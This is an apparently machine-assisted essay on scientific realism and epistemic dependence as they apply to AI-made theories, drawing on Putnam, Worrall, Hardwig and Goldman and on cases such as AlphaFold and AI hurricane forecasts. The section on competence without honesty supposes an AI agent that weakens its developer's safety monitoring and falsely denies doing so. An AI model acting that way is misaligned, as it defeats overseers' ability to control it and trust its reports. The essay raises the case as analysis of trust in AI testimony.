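Scientific realists hold that the best theories are approximately true and that the things they describe, such as electrons, exist. Hilary Putnam defended realism in 1975 as "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle", a line that Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote. If electrons did not exist, it would be an extraordinary coincidence that engineers who assume they do can build working computer chips. Realists conclude that successful theories are probably true, or nearly so, because truth best explains their success. Defenders of this argument often count only novel predictions as success, because anyone can adjust a theory until it fits what is already known.

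This argument needs some adjustment before it applies to a network, which is a long list of numbers rather than a statement like Newton's law that can be true or false. But something that isn't a statement can still be accurate, as a map can. In 2024 the philosophers Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel proposed a no-miracles argument for AI systems that they considered at least as plausible as the original. A talk called *What's hidden inside predictively successful deep learning models?* raised two doubts about that version and offered a replacement, which Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel published as *Explaining AI's successes* (2026). They say that a network "quasi-represents" its subject if its insides match the subject as a good map would, even though nobody meant them to be about anything. Such a network is likely to predict well and other networks are unlikely to, so a network that predicts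 well probably quasi-represents its subject.

Hooker and Hooker (2017), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, draw nearly the opposite lesson. They say networks produce "naked predictions", numbers with no account of what exists. If naked predictions can be as successful as theories about atoms and forces, success doesn't seem to require a true description of the world. But a network can contain information its users don't see. The double-pendulum variables, for example, contained the arms' angles and speeds in scrambled form.

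### Does training explain the success?

Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, object that most of the network outputs engineers call predictions aren't novel in the sense the argument requires. They trained a small network on tissue images from one Dutch hospital to recognise breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. Given one cancerous and one healthy image from slides not used in training, it rated the cancerous one higher about 98 per cent of the time. For a second hospital, which prepared and stained its slides differently, the figure was 94 per cent.

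The network had not seen any of these test images. But Pizzochero and Ratti argue that training fits a network to patterns in its data rather than to individual images, and new slides from the first hospital contain the same patterns. They therefore count success on those slides as accommodation, meaning a fit to evidence that shaped the model. They treat images from the second hospital as a mixed case.

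Pizzochero and Ratti measured how far each image from the second hospital was from the ten most similar training images, as the network represented them, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely unlike). The median distance was 0.11 for images the network classified correctly and 0.19 for those it got wrong, so it did best on images that resembled its training data. They found a similar pattern in a much larger model that fills in missing parts of protein sequences. Its correct answers for proteins catalogued in 2026, about five years after its training data ended, had a median distance of 0.17. Pizzochero and Ratti conclude that the training already explains most successes of this kind, so truth isn't needed to explain them.

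A weakness of the scale is that it measures similarity inside the network. A network that had really learned what cancer looks like would ignore the stain and place the two hospitals' images close together. A low score could therefore mean either that the new case was easy or that the network had correctly ignored a superficial difference.

Their conclusion also resembles an older reply to Putnam. Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that the success of current theories is no more surprising than the fact that mice run from cats, because in both cases the unsuccessful ones have died out. Realists answer that this explains why the surviving theories fitted past evidence, but not why they continue to fit new evidence. Likewise, training on one hospital's slides can't explain a network's success on the second hospital's unless the slides have something in common that the network picked up. Pizzochero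 and Ratti accept this much and treat success under changed conditions as the best evidence that a network has found a real pattern.

### Fresnel's ether

In 1981 Larry Laudan attacked the no-miracles argument with a list of theories that had been successful but were false. One was the theory that light is a wave in the ether, an invisible medium that was supposed to fill all of space.

Augustin Fresnel entered a wave theory of light in a competition of the French Academy of Sciences in 1818. One of the judges, Siméon-Denis Poisson, worked out that if Fresnel was right, a bright spot should appear in the middle of the shadow of a small round disc. Poisson thought this absurd, but François Arago tried the experiment and found the spot. It is hard to imagine a better novel prediction. Fresnel went on to derive equations for how much light a surface reflects. For light that hits glass head-on,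 they give

share reflected = ((*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1))²

where *n* is the refractive index, about 1.5 for ordinary glass. The answer is (0.5/2.5)², or 4 per cent, which is correct. Fresnel thought he was calculating the vibrations of the ether, and there is no ether.

John Worrall replied in 1989 that Fresnel was wrong about what light is but right about its structure. In James Clerk Maxwell's later theory, light is a wave in electric and magnetic fields, and Fresnel's equations follow from it unchanged. Only the meaning of the symbols differs, so a quantity that Fresnel took for the motion of the ether now stands for the strength of a field. Worrall's position, structural realism, is that success is evidence for a theory's mathematical structure and not for its account of what the world contains. Maxwell's own work also fits this view. He first reached his theory through a mechanical model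 of "molecular vortices", which physicists later dropped while keeping the equations, as Shalyt, Regev and colleagues note in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026). Fresnel's case is unusually neat, though, because old equations more often survive only as an approximation, as Newton's law of gravity does in Einstein's theory.

Other realists say that Fresnel's calculations didn't depend on the ether, so their success never supported its existence. But this is much easier to see now than it was in 1820. With an opaque model, people might not be able to tell even in hindsight whether its predictions depended on a particular assumption, because they don't know what the parts of the model stand for.

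### What would survive from a network?

Worrall could put Fresnel's equations next to Maxwell's and compare them. If a theory has no readable equations, researchers need something else to compare.

Researchers could train many networks on the same problem and look for what all the successful ones share. The double-pendulum software found different variables every time it restarted, but it always found four, which is a small piece of shared structure. What the networks share has to be fairly specific to mean anything. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman pointed out that claiming some things are related in a certain pattern conveys almost no information unless the relations are specified, because any large enough collection can be arranged to fit the pattern. A network contains millions of numbers, so researchers could likewise find some match between it and nearly anything. Networks with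 similar designs and data may also share the same mistakes.

A second option is to look for what persists when the conditions change, instead of when the theory changes. The cancer network worked at both hospitals, so its success at both can't have come from the first hospital's stain. Some structure carried over, but the result doesn't show what it was.

Even so, a history like Laudan's would be hard to write for networks. Physicists know the ether theory was false because it made a claim they could later reject. When a network fails, engineers usually retrain it. Shalyt and colleagues point out that a predictor with no explicit structure can't go through the kind of crisis Kuhn described, because it "can only be re-optimized". The new version may have dropped something as important as the ether without anyone knowing.

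### Theories nobody has thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford raised a different problem in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*. To argue that a theory is true because it best explains the evidence, scientists have to compare it with its rivals, and they can compare only the rivals they have thought of. In 1700, nobody had thought of general relativity, although it would have explained physicists' observations just as well as Newton's theory did. Stanford found the same thing repeatedly in the history of science and concluded that today's scientists are probably also missing serious alternatives.

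Machines that search more widely should weaken this argument, because it depends on a record of failures by human scientists and a program may not overlook the same possibilities. If a program searched every formula up to a certain length and found only one that fitted the data, scientists would have a reason to trust that formula that Newton's contemporaries never had for trusting his.

A search covers only the possibilities its designers allow. A program that combines known optical components won't discover a new law of optics. Training a network is also a search, through the possible settings of its adjustable numbers, and it stops at one that works. Another run from a different starting point usually stops at different settings, which may predict equally well. Researchers then have many alternatives and no obvious way to choose between them. Finding more candidates also makes it more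 likely that a false one will pass a test by luck.

### How many of the theories that pass are true?

Suppose that scientists test 1,000 candidate theories, of which 10 are true. All 10 true theories pass the test, and so do 5 per cent of the 990 false ones, or about 50. The chance that a theory which passes is true is therefore

10/(10 + 49.5) ≈ 17 per cent

True theories always succeed here and false ones rarely do, so both premises of the no-miracles argument hold. Yet most of the successful theories are false. P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender made this objection in 2004, saying that the argument leaves out the base rate, the share of candidate theories that were true to begin with.

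A wider search can make the problem worse. If a machine proposes 100,000 candidates and still only 10 are true, about 5,000 false ones will pass, and a theory that passes has a 0.2 per cent chance of being true. To get back to 17 per cent, the scientists would need a test that lets through only 1 false theory in 2,000. A narrow search can miss the true theory, which is the danger Stanford describes. If none of the 1,000 candidates is true, every theory that passes is false. Repeated tests of different kinds can improve the odds quickly.

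Defenders of the no-miracles argument can reply that the success rate is evidence about the base rate. If 300 of the 1,000 theories had passed, luck couldn't explain most of the passes, because only 5 per cent of false theories pass. About 263 would have to be true, so a theory that passes would have an 88 per cent chance of being true. This reply requires an honest count of the failures. Scientists seldom publish failed theories, but a program can record every candidate it tries, which makes machine-made theories easier to assess than human ones in this respect.

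The reply also requires an estimate of how often false theories pass, and the 5 per cent figure is invented. The real rate could be far higher for a flexible network tested on cases like its training data.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

The experiment on planetary orbits by Vafa and colleagues is the clearest test so far of whether successful prediction requires the right theory. They trained a network with 109 million adjustable numbers to predict planets' next positions, using 10 million simulated solar systems with up to ten planets each. In new systems, its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that planets stay where they are. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

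The forces it gave after further training were poor. For our own solar system, the researchers supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits and left the network to fill in the rest. Then they retrained it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems and ran a formula search on its answers for five samples. With *r* for distance and *m*₁ and *m*₂ for the two masses, Newton's law makes the force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², but the search found these formulas instead:

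| Sample | Force proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^*m*₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't include the distance. The network probably didn't contain these laws, because the search could use only a few operations, including sines and cosines, and had to return something. The odd formulas are better read as a sign that no simple law fitted. The test could have succeeded, since the same search found Newton's law all five times when the researchers replaced the network with a simple method that was given the true positions, velocities and masses.

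Networks that learned the board game Othello suggest that a model can predict well by learning only what its task requires. They nearly always chose legal moves, but when Vafa and colleagues trained them to reconstruct the board, the networks often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one.

The strongest objection is that the retraining damaged what the network had learned. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment but left the trained network unchanged. They estimated the force from a weighted sum of the network's internal activity. On systems outside the training range, this estimate had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the retrained network. A formula search on the estimate found a 1/*r*² term plus a leftover term. They attribute the retrained network's poor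 result to the retraining data, in which every star had the same mass, and they found that retraining had weakened the network's information about speed and distance.

This shows that the first experiment underestimated the network, but it doesn't show that the network had learned Newton's law. The readout was still wrong by about 25 per cent on average. The explanation about star masses also fits the solar-system test better than it fits the five formulas, because Vafa and colleagues got those after retraining the network on stars of many different masses. And a network can contain information that it doesn't use in its predictions.

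Liu and colleagues found that their ellipse-fitting network predicted better than the one that calculated forces, because a curve fitted through many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone who judged the two networks by their predictive success would have preferred the one that fitted ellipses, which makes this result more awkward for the no-miracles argument.

The ellipses were correct for a single planet, but a second massive planet would pull the first off its ellipse, while Newton's law would still hold. Liu and colleagues expect that only the force-based network could generalize to cases very unlike its training data, though they didn't test this.

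The latest follow-up gives realists some encouragement. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained a similar network to output each planet's angular momentum, a quantity that stays constant along an orbit. The network's orbit forecasts improved, even though it didn't use those outputs to make them. In a separate test on pendulum videos, a model with some mechanics built in had an average error of 0.22 radians over 400 steps, compared with 0.88 for one without. But they also found that a model could get better at estimating physical quantities without making better long-range forecasts. The right structure often helps with prediction, but not reliably enough to infer one from the other.

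### Three beliefs that success might support

Predictive success most easily justifies the belief that a model will keep working on the same kind of case. If a network gets all of 1,000 randomly chosen cases right, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on such cases is below 0.3 per cent, without knowing anything about how it works. That guarantee no longer applies when the cases change, and someone who doesn't understand the model may not know which changes matter. For example, a hospital that switched to a new tissue stain might not think to retest its cancer-detection network.

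Believing that a model has the right structure requires more justification. The model has to succeed in cases where one with the wrong structure would probably fail, such as orbits with a second massive planet. Its success also has to concern the structure in question. AlphaFold 2 predicts the final shapes of proteins extremely well, but Kaiser and colleagues quote the biochemist Alan Fersht's remark that working out how a protein folds into its shape is a different type of challenge. Even a large number of correct shapes is little evidence that AlphaFold has the folding process right.

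Believing that a theory is true goes further still. Newton's law of gravity has the right structure for nearly every purpose, but Mercury's orbit shows that it is false. With an opaque theory, it is also unclear what people would be believing. Fresnel told his readers what the ether was, so they could believe in it, and later physicists could stop believing in it. If an uninterpreted network controlled flames perfectly, people could believe that whatever it had encoded about flames was accurate. But they couldn't say what that was, so they would be trusting the network more than believing a theory.

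## Can an AI system be trusted as a scientific expert?

People who act on a network's predictions without knowing what it has encoded are trusting it, as laypeople trust physicists and physicists trust one another. Philosophers call this *epistemic dependence*, which means relying on someone else for a belief whose evidence one cannot assess oneself. They have fairly detailed views about when such dependence is reasonable, but most of them developed those views with human experts in mind.

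### A paper with 99 authors

The philosopher John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) takes its main example from particle physics. In 1983 a team at the Stanford Linear Accelerator published a short paper, with 99 authors, on how often high-energy light produces "charmed" particles. One author, William Bugg, told Hardwig that preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data took about 50 more. Five groups in different places then went through the photographs, measured 300,000 interesting events and found 47 that involved charmed particles.

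Many of the paper's 99 authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. All were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require, and neither they nor the theorists could have built the equipment.

Suppose Ann has evidence for a claim, and Bob has good reason to think she does. Hardwig argues that Bob then has good reason to believe the claim too, even if he could never follow her evidence. Bob's reason is odd because it supports only the belief that Ann knows what she is talking about, and doesn't strengthen the case for the claim. Bob may also believe Ann because Carol vouches for her, but Hardwig insists that any such chain has to end with someone who has the evidence.

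Hardwig offers two possible answers to the question of who knew the result of the charm experiment. Either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding the claim, or only the team as a whole knew the result.

If a machine supplies part of the evidence, it matters whether individuals can know things vicariously or only the community can know them. If vicarious knowledge is possible, people could know things through a machine, as long as they had good reason to think it was in a position to know them. If only the community knows, its members must have all the evidence between them, so any part that no human can supply would be missing unless the machine counts as a member.

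### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Hardwig thought laypeople could spot only the more obvious quacks. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, was more hopeful. He listed five kinds of evidence a novice might use to choose between two experts who disagree: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records. A novice who lacks an expert's reasons for a claim can still have grounds to think those reasons are good. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, treats choosing among AI systems as a counterpart to the novice's choice between experts.

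Novices can seldom judge the premises of an expert's argument, but they can see how well each expert answers objections. If one answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns against reading much into quick, smooth replies, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give those too. This warning matters more for language models, which can write fluently about almost anything. Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, describes the typical errors of generative AI as incorrect but superficially plausible, and novices find such errors the hardest to notice. Some oversight methods have AI systems argue against each other for this reason. When a program can check every step of an argument, nobody has to judge the expertise of whoever made it.

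Agreement among experts looks like stronger evidence, but Goldman showed that it can be worth nothing. Suppose two experts, X and Y, both believe a hypothesis *H*. To update on this, a novice multiplies the odds of *H* by two fractions, where P(A | B) is the probability of A given B:

P(X believes *H* | *H* is true) / P(X believes *H* | *H* is false)

P(Y believes *H* | X does and *H* is true) / P(Y believes *H* | X does and *H* is false)

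Suppose X believes *H* 80 per cent of the time if it is true and 20 per cent of the time if it is false. The first fraction is then 4, and a novice who began at 50 per cent moves to 80 per cent. If Y is just as reliable and works independently, the second fraction is also 4, and the novice reaches 94 per cent. But if Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes, the second fraction is 1, and the novice stays at 80 per cent, however many such disciples there are. The fraction is also 1 if Y goes along with X only 40 per cent of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong.

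Copies of one AI model are a lot like disciples. Asking the same model a question a thousand times mainly tests its consistency, and even models from different companies may share mistakes. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle does seem too strong for some human followers. A person's choice of teacher after carefully comparing several is some evidence that the teacher is good, but a copy of a model made no such choice.

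The third kind of evidence is appraisal by others, including degrees and other credentials. Goldman treats a credential as a form of agreement, because examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners accept. Benchmarks are exams for AI systems. They are informative as long as somebody knows the right answers, so they can show that a system has mastered existing physics but provide much less evidence about a theory that goes beyond it.

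People could ask other AI systems to do the appraising. *Critically Engaged Pragmatism* (Lee, 2026) warns that scientists have a history of using signs of credibility for purposes they don't suit, and that AI tools for evaluating science are particularly prone to this misuse. For example, people could end up using a score that measures whether a paper reports its methods properly to judge whether its conclusions are true.

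Goldman illustrates how interests can bias experts with a study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI system has no salary or career to protect, but the interests of the company that trained it can still bias its answers, and training can favour answers that users like over answers that are right. Goldman thought a bias was hardest for a novice to detect when a whole field shared it, because other experts then couldn't expose it. Users of AI systems have the same problem if a few companies train all the leading systems in similar ways.

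Goldman considered track records perhaps the best evidence of all. Novices can use them even if they can't judge an expert's answers at first, because a claim can be beyond novices at one time and obvious to them later. In 2001 only an expert could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to check. If someone keeps getting such things right, a novice can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that the person must have some special way of knowing them. This inference is stronger when there were thousands of possible answers and only a few would have worked.

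A track record can support trust in a machine as well as in a person. AlphaFold's reputation rests on predictions that biologists could compare with protein structures they had measured. But a record supports trust in the next answer only if the same ability produces that answer and the earlier ones. This is a fair assumption about human astronomers, who can probably explain eclipses if they can predict them. The network that Vafa and colleagues trained on planetary orbits, however, predicted positions very well but gave poor answers about forces. A record also applies only to a particular version of a system, which its makers may replace before the record is very long.

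Some claims never become obvious to novices. People can check whether a machine's theory of flames predicts the next flare-up, but they may never be able to tell whether its explanation of the flare-ups is right. Duede and Davey borrow a similar case from Tyler Burge, in which nobody can follow a mathematical genius's explanations. If the genius has been right often enough, people have good inductive grounds for believing the next theorem, but Duede and Davey say that this still falls short of mathematical knowledge.

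### Does science need trust, or only reliability?

Goldman's tests mostly concern whether an expert is likely to be right. Several philosophers think scientists need more than this from one another. In *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen (2023) calls this the *necessary trust view*. It goes back to Hardwig, who wrote in 1991 that the trustworthiness of a community's members is "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge".

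The view depends on a distinction between trust and reliance. A climber who relies on a rope is disappointed if it breaks, but not betrayed, as a scientist would be by a colleague who invents data. Scientists can't repeat all of one another's work, so they have to trust their colleagues to be careful and honest, and not to steal their ideas. They also have to trust their colleagues' value judgements. Someone who designs a cancer test, for example, has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid missing a tumour.

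Scientists have always used instruments they don't understand. Koskinen explains that this caused no trouble for the view because a biologist who couldn't build a microscope can trust the people who did, since they know how it works and can answer for it. But even the developers of many AI systems can't follow how those systems reach their results, so nobody can take full, informed responsibility for them.

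Koskinen illustrates the danger with an experiment by Brown and colleagues, who designed a small, round, colourful patch that anyone can print. When they put it in a scene, image-labelling programs classified the picture as a toaster, whatever else it showed. The reason isn't entirely clear. A person would notice that mistake at once, but might miss a subtler one in a scientific image.

Scientists trust one another even though human minds are opaque too. Koskinen's answer to this objection is that scientists accept a colleague's claim because of its public justification, which may look nothing like the original train of thought. An AI system's claim may have no justification apart from the process that produced it. She accepts that people can use an opaque system to find an idea if they then justify it by other means. Her argument therefore doesn't apply to the Riemann proof, only to cases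 in which the machine's output is itself the evidence.

The main rival position is *computational reliabilism*, which Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed in 2018. Doboszewski and Elder quote a later statement of it by Durán and Karin Jongsma, who say researchers may believe an AI system's results if its algorithm "yields, most of the time, trustworthy results". Nobody has to know how it does so. As Koskinen reports, Durán and Formanek list several sources of evidence for reliability:

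- tests of whether the program calculates correctly and whether its results match the world
- tests of whether the results survive changes in the assumptions
- the history of similar methods, including their failures
- the knowledge of experts

Koskinen agrees that this describes how scientists actually use opaque systems. Her complaint is that it leaves out responsibility.

In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) thinks Koskinen asks for too much. Scientists draw uncertain conclusions even without AI, so it may be unreasonable to demand full transparency from a machine before believing it. His article was the latest in an exchange with Koskinen, whose previous contribution was *We Still Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*.

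In *Of opaque oracles* (2025), Ortmann replies more directly, offering AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample. Ortmann argues that biologists can rely on it without anyone understanding everything the network learned in training, as long as trustworthy researchers have properly gathered good evidence that it is reliable for the job. Biologists still have to trust other people, but now they trust those who tested the instrument rather than those who built it.

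Ortmann's reply seems right about AlphaFold, and it also deals with part of the worry about value judgements. Testers can measure how many tumours a network misses and how many false alarms it raises, and an accountable person can decide whether the balance is acceptable. But the reply requires testers who can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Biologists can do that for protein shapes because they can measure them in other ways. If people can't interpret a theory's claims, they can only test its predictions, and then they can vouch only for those predictions.

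Duede argued in a 2022 paper that AI systems resemble both scientific instruments and human experts, but that neither comparison explains why anyone should believe these systems are reliable. Scientists usually trust a thermometer because they know how it works and how well it has performed, but with a trained network they know only how well it has performed. They trust an expert partly because of her training and her standing among people who can judge her work. A network is trained only in a very different sense, and it has no such standing to lose. Duede sees this as a reason to look for a third kind of justification, and Durán and Formanek's list might be a starting point.

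In practice the two sides want similar things. *Foundation models for research* (2025) proposes that scientists keep the word "trust" for people and their organisations and speak only of relying on AI models and agents, so that it stays clear who is responsible. A reliabilist could accept that without changing how laboratories test their software. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* adds that AI systems might one day be held responsible too. They currently stake no reputation on their claims, and a scientific community can't discipline them as it does its members. But communities decide who can be held responsible, and they have changed their minds about that before.

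### Competence without honesty

Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. Someone could meet this definition and still lie. Hardwig thought that laypeople should nearly always defer to experts unless they have reason to suspect bias or bad faith. He observed that bad faith matters much less between equals, because they can test each other's arguments and will detect it.

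If an AI agent weakened the monitoring its developer uses to keep it safe and then denied having done so, the developer could discover that the denial was false only with evidence other than the agent's word. The false denial wouldn't show that the agent meant to deceive anyone, since it might misreport its own actions without anything like a motive.

Even a little dishonesty makes an AI system's testimony about surprising hypotheses much weaker evidence. Suppose a system reports that a hypothesis is true, and that only 1 per cent of such hypotheses are true. If the system is always honest and judges 99 per cent of hypotheses correctly, its report raises the probability to 50 per cent. If it instead says yes regardless of its judgement in 5 per cent of cases, its report raises the probability to only about 14 per cent. Making the system more competent hardly helps. Even if its honest judgements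 were perfect, the probability would rise to only 17 per cent, because most of its yeses would come from the cases in which it wasn't reporting its judgement.

A track record would reveal a 5 per cent rate of false reports if they were spread evenly over all the questions, but they might not be. People can compile a record only from claims they were able to check, so a system that was accurate about those and careless or deceptive about the rest would have a perfect record. Scientists who commit fraud have exploited the same gap, because their colleagues rarely repeat an experiment unless it is important and something about it looks wrong. A suspicious colleague could still repeat it, however.

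### When there is nobody else to ask

Hardwig admitted he had struggled with first-year calculus and might never be able to grasp the evidence for relativity, however long he tried. So it is nothing new for a person to depend permanently on claims he can't assess. But if Hardwig doubted one physicist, he could ask others who had the training he lacked. Goldman's tests also rely on such people, who set the exams and, once a few of them have proved themselves by their track records, can vouch for others.

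There may be no human who understands a machine-made theory. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* makes this its main reply to the objection that science has always run on trust. It argues that depending on a human expert is acceptable because someone in the community still understands the theory, and others can question that person and hold them to account. If no human understands an AI system's output, the whole community is in Hardwig's position with relativity, and the only experts left to consult are other machines.

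Hardwig's rule was that a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence, but he didn't say that this had to be a human being, so perhaps it could be a machine. People would then need good reason to believe that the machine had the evidence and was reporting it honestly. They could use its record on questions they could check to judge whether it had the evidence. But they would have very little basis for judging its honesty, because they could not compare its reports with the evidence.

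Nobody has yet had to rely on an AI's scientific theory without being able to check it. Biologists can measure a protein that AlphaFold has predicted, and a proof assistant can check a proof that no one has read. AlphaZero's chess may come closest, because when it disagrees with a world champion about a move, no human player is better qualified to decide which is right. But anyone can still play the game out and see who wins.

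## How can people test a theory they cannot follow?

Scientists can often test a machine's idea without understanding it. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that an opaque network does no harm if researchers use it only to suggest a hypothesis, which they then test by ordinary means. He relies on the distinction between the context of discovery, in which someone comes up with an idea, and the context of justification, in which scientists give reasons to accept it. Under this distinction, scientists can accept an idea that came from a dream if they have independent reasons to support it.

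One of Duede's examples is about mathematical knots. Mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometry was connected to its signature, a whole number that they calculate by algebra, but they didn't know how. They trained a network to guess the signature from geometric measurements. It was right 78 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for chance, so there was probably something to find. Its accuracy depended mainly on three of the measurements. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the slope, and guessed how it related to the signature. They then constructed knots that broke their first guess, improved it, and proved that

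|2 × signature − slope| ≤ *c* × volume/(injectivity radius)³

where *c* is a fixed number, and the volume and injectivity radius are further geometric measurements. The proof doesn't mention the network.

His other example is a network that predicted where aftershocks would follow an earthquake. Given one place that had an aftershock and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly 85 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the best existing theory. Researchers compared its predictions with known physical quantities and found three that explained nearly all the variation in the predictions. Geophysicists hadn't thought these quantities relevant, and none was among the network's inputs or outputs. The improved theory has to fit the earthquakes and the laws of physics, regardless of how the network made its predictions.

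This argument fails when the output is itself the claim. Duede gives the example of protein folding, where AlphaFold gives biologists a structure rather than a hint about where to look for one. He thinks a good score on held-back data is usually not enough to meet a science's standards, and that for now only seeing how the network reasons could make up for the shortfall.

Testing a theory by its predictions also fails when only the machine can say what the theory predicts. The mathematicians could look for knots that broke their conjecture because they knew what it implied. Poisson derived the bright spot from Fresnel's theory of light because he thought it would disprove the theory. People can't do this with a theory they can't follow, so they have to ask the machine for predictions. If it also chooses which ones to offer, it may leave out the risky ones. A second machine that had learned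 the theory could look for the consequences most likely to be false, as Poisson did. Without a second machine, people can at least choose what to ask the first one to predict.

### Blind predictions of protein shapes

Protein scientists have tested predictions of protein structure against secret answers since 1994, when John Moult and others set up a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). Some earlier successes may have involved proteins whose shapes the predictors already knew, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021). CASP's organisers collect proteins whose measured structures are not yet public and release only the sequence of amino acids, the units that make up the chain. Assessors, who know the teams only by number, then compare each prediction with the measured structure.

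The main score uses one carbon atom in each amino acid. Assessors lay the prediction over the real structure and calculate what percentage of these atoms lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their true positions. The score is the average of the four percentages, so percentages of 75, 90, 97 and 100 give a score of 90.5. A largely random structure gets about 20, and one that scores above 95 is as accurate as a model built from experimental data. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4. It usually scored above 80 even on the hardest proteins, where the next-best predictions were below 60.

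One assessor, Nick Grishin, said that the anonymous group had either nearly solved the problem or "cheated somehow". Lupas and his colleagues tested this with a protein whose structure nobody knew, so the answer could not have leaked. They had X-ray data on the protein but had failed for almost a decade to turn it into a structure. X-ray detectors record how strong the scattered waves are but not how they line up, and researchers can fill in the missing part if they start from a model that is already nearly right. AlphaFold's model was good enough for them to solve the structure readily, while the other teams' models had too many local errors.

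This seems to me enough to justify believing AlphaFold about ordinary proteins, even though Duede says we need to see inside the model. AlphaFold scored well on familiar data, and its prediction also let researchers interpret measurements that had baffled them. Lupas and colleagues suspect that the problem was too hard for human minds to solve, but people could easily check the answers.

CASP has also found where such methods fail. In the 2024 round, predictions for most single proteins matched experiment about as closely as experimental error allows, according to *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025). But almost all predictions for RNA, another kind of large biological molecule, were poor unless scientists already had a similar structure. Predictions were also poor for three of the eight targets in which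 an antibody or a similar molecule binds another protein. CASP chose the categories for its latest round to focus on such weaknesses (CASP, 2026).

That round's conference opened in Rome on 30 November. The same day, the Xinhua reporters 毛 and 杨 (2026) reported in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* ("Chinese researchers take several first places in protein structure contest") that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin had come first in several categories, including immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs and picks the best of their structures. The report gives rankings but no accuracy figures, and a team can come first in a category where every team predicts poorly.

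### A season of hurricanes

Weather forecasts can be tested much more often than a contest held every two years allows, because forecasters see within days whether a prediction was right. Google DeepMind's hurricane model learned from past weather instead of calculating each forecast from the laws of physics. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, by 6 September, the model had predicted storms' paths better in 2026 than any other publicly available model. Its five-day forecasts beat the official ones from the US National Hurricane Center by as much as 30 per cent. *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (Google DeepMind, 2026) announced that the company was releasing the model openly, so outsiders can test it on storms they choose.

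In October, the model forecast Hurricane Isaias's landfall three days ahead. It predicted the time to within a few hours and came closest to the actual location, Destin, Florida, as Lowry (2026) reports in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*. The leading American and European physics-based systems predicted landfall too far west and at least a day late.

The record is impressive but shorter than it looks. Forecasts made a few hours apart for the same storm tend to share their errors, so the number of separate tests is closer to the number of storms than to the number of forecasts. Isaias was the first Atlantic hurricane of the season, as Meszaros (2026) notes in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, so the Atlantic storms in the September figures were all weaker than hurricanes. The official forecasters also give up some accuracy by changing their forecasts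 gradually, because people have to plan evacuations around them.

Accurate predictions of one quantity can be weak evidence that a model will predict another well. The European weather centre's AI model predicted storms' paths well in 2025, but its forecasts of their strength were worse than a simple average of past storms. Its developers have since added a correction that cut the error to a third in tests on the 2025 storms. They already knew how strong those storms had been, so the correction still needs to be tested on new storms.

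### Changing something on purpose

A model can forecast well without getting causes right. A falling barometer helps predict a storm, but pushing the needle down won't cause one. To test a claim about causes, people have to change the supposed cause and see whether the result matches the model's prediction.

People can make a protein that an AI has designed and check whether it works, whereas they can't make a hurricane to test a forecast. *“长江杯”全球AI蛋白质设计挑战赛启动* (江, 2026) describes a contest launched in China in September in which teams use AI to design small proteins that bind to chosen targets. There are 20¹⁰⁰ possible chains of 100 amino acids, and very few of them would do a particular job. The organisers plan to make at least 5,000 of the designs and test them all by the same procedures. They would learn more by also making some proteins that the AI systems predicted would fail. If those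 worked just as often, the successes would not be evidence that the systems can predict which proteins work.

Other laboratories can repeat the experiment without understanding the theory, as long as they have clear instructions. This can reveal faults in one laboratory's equipment or habits. But if a machine wrote both the instructions and the software that analyses the data, all the laboratories could repeat the same mistake. The repetitions provide stronger evidence if each laboratory measures the result in its own way.

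### Perrin's thirteen numbers

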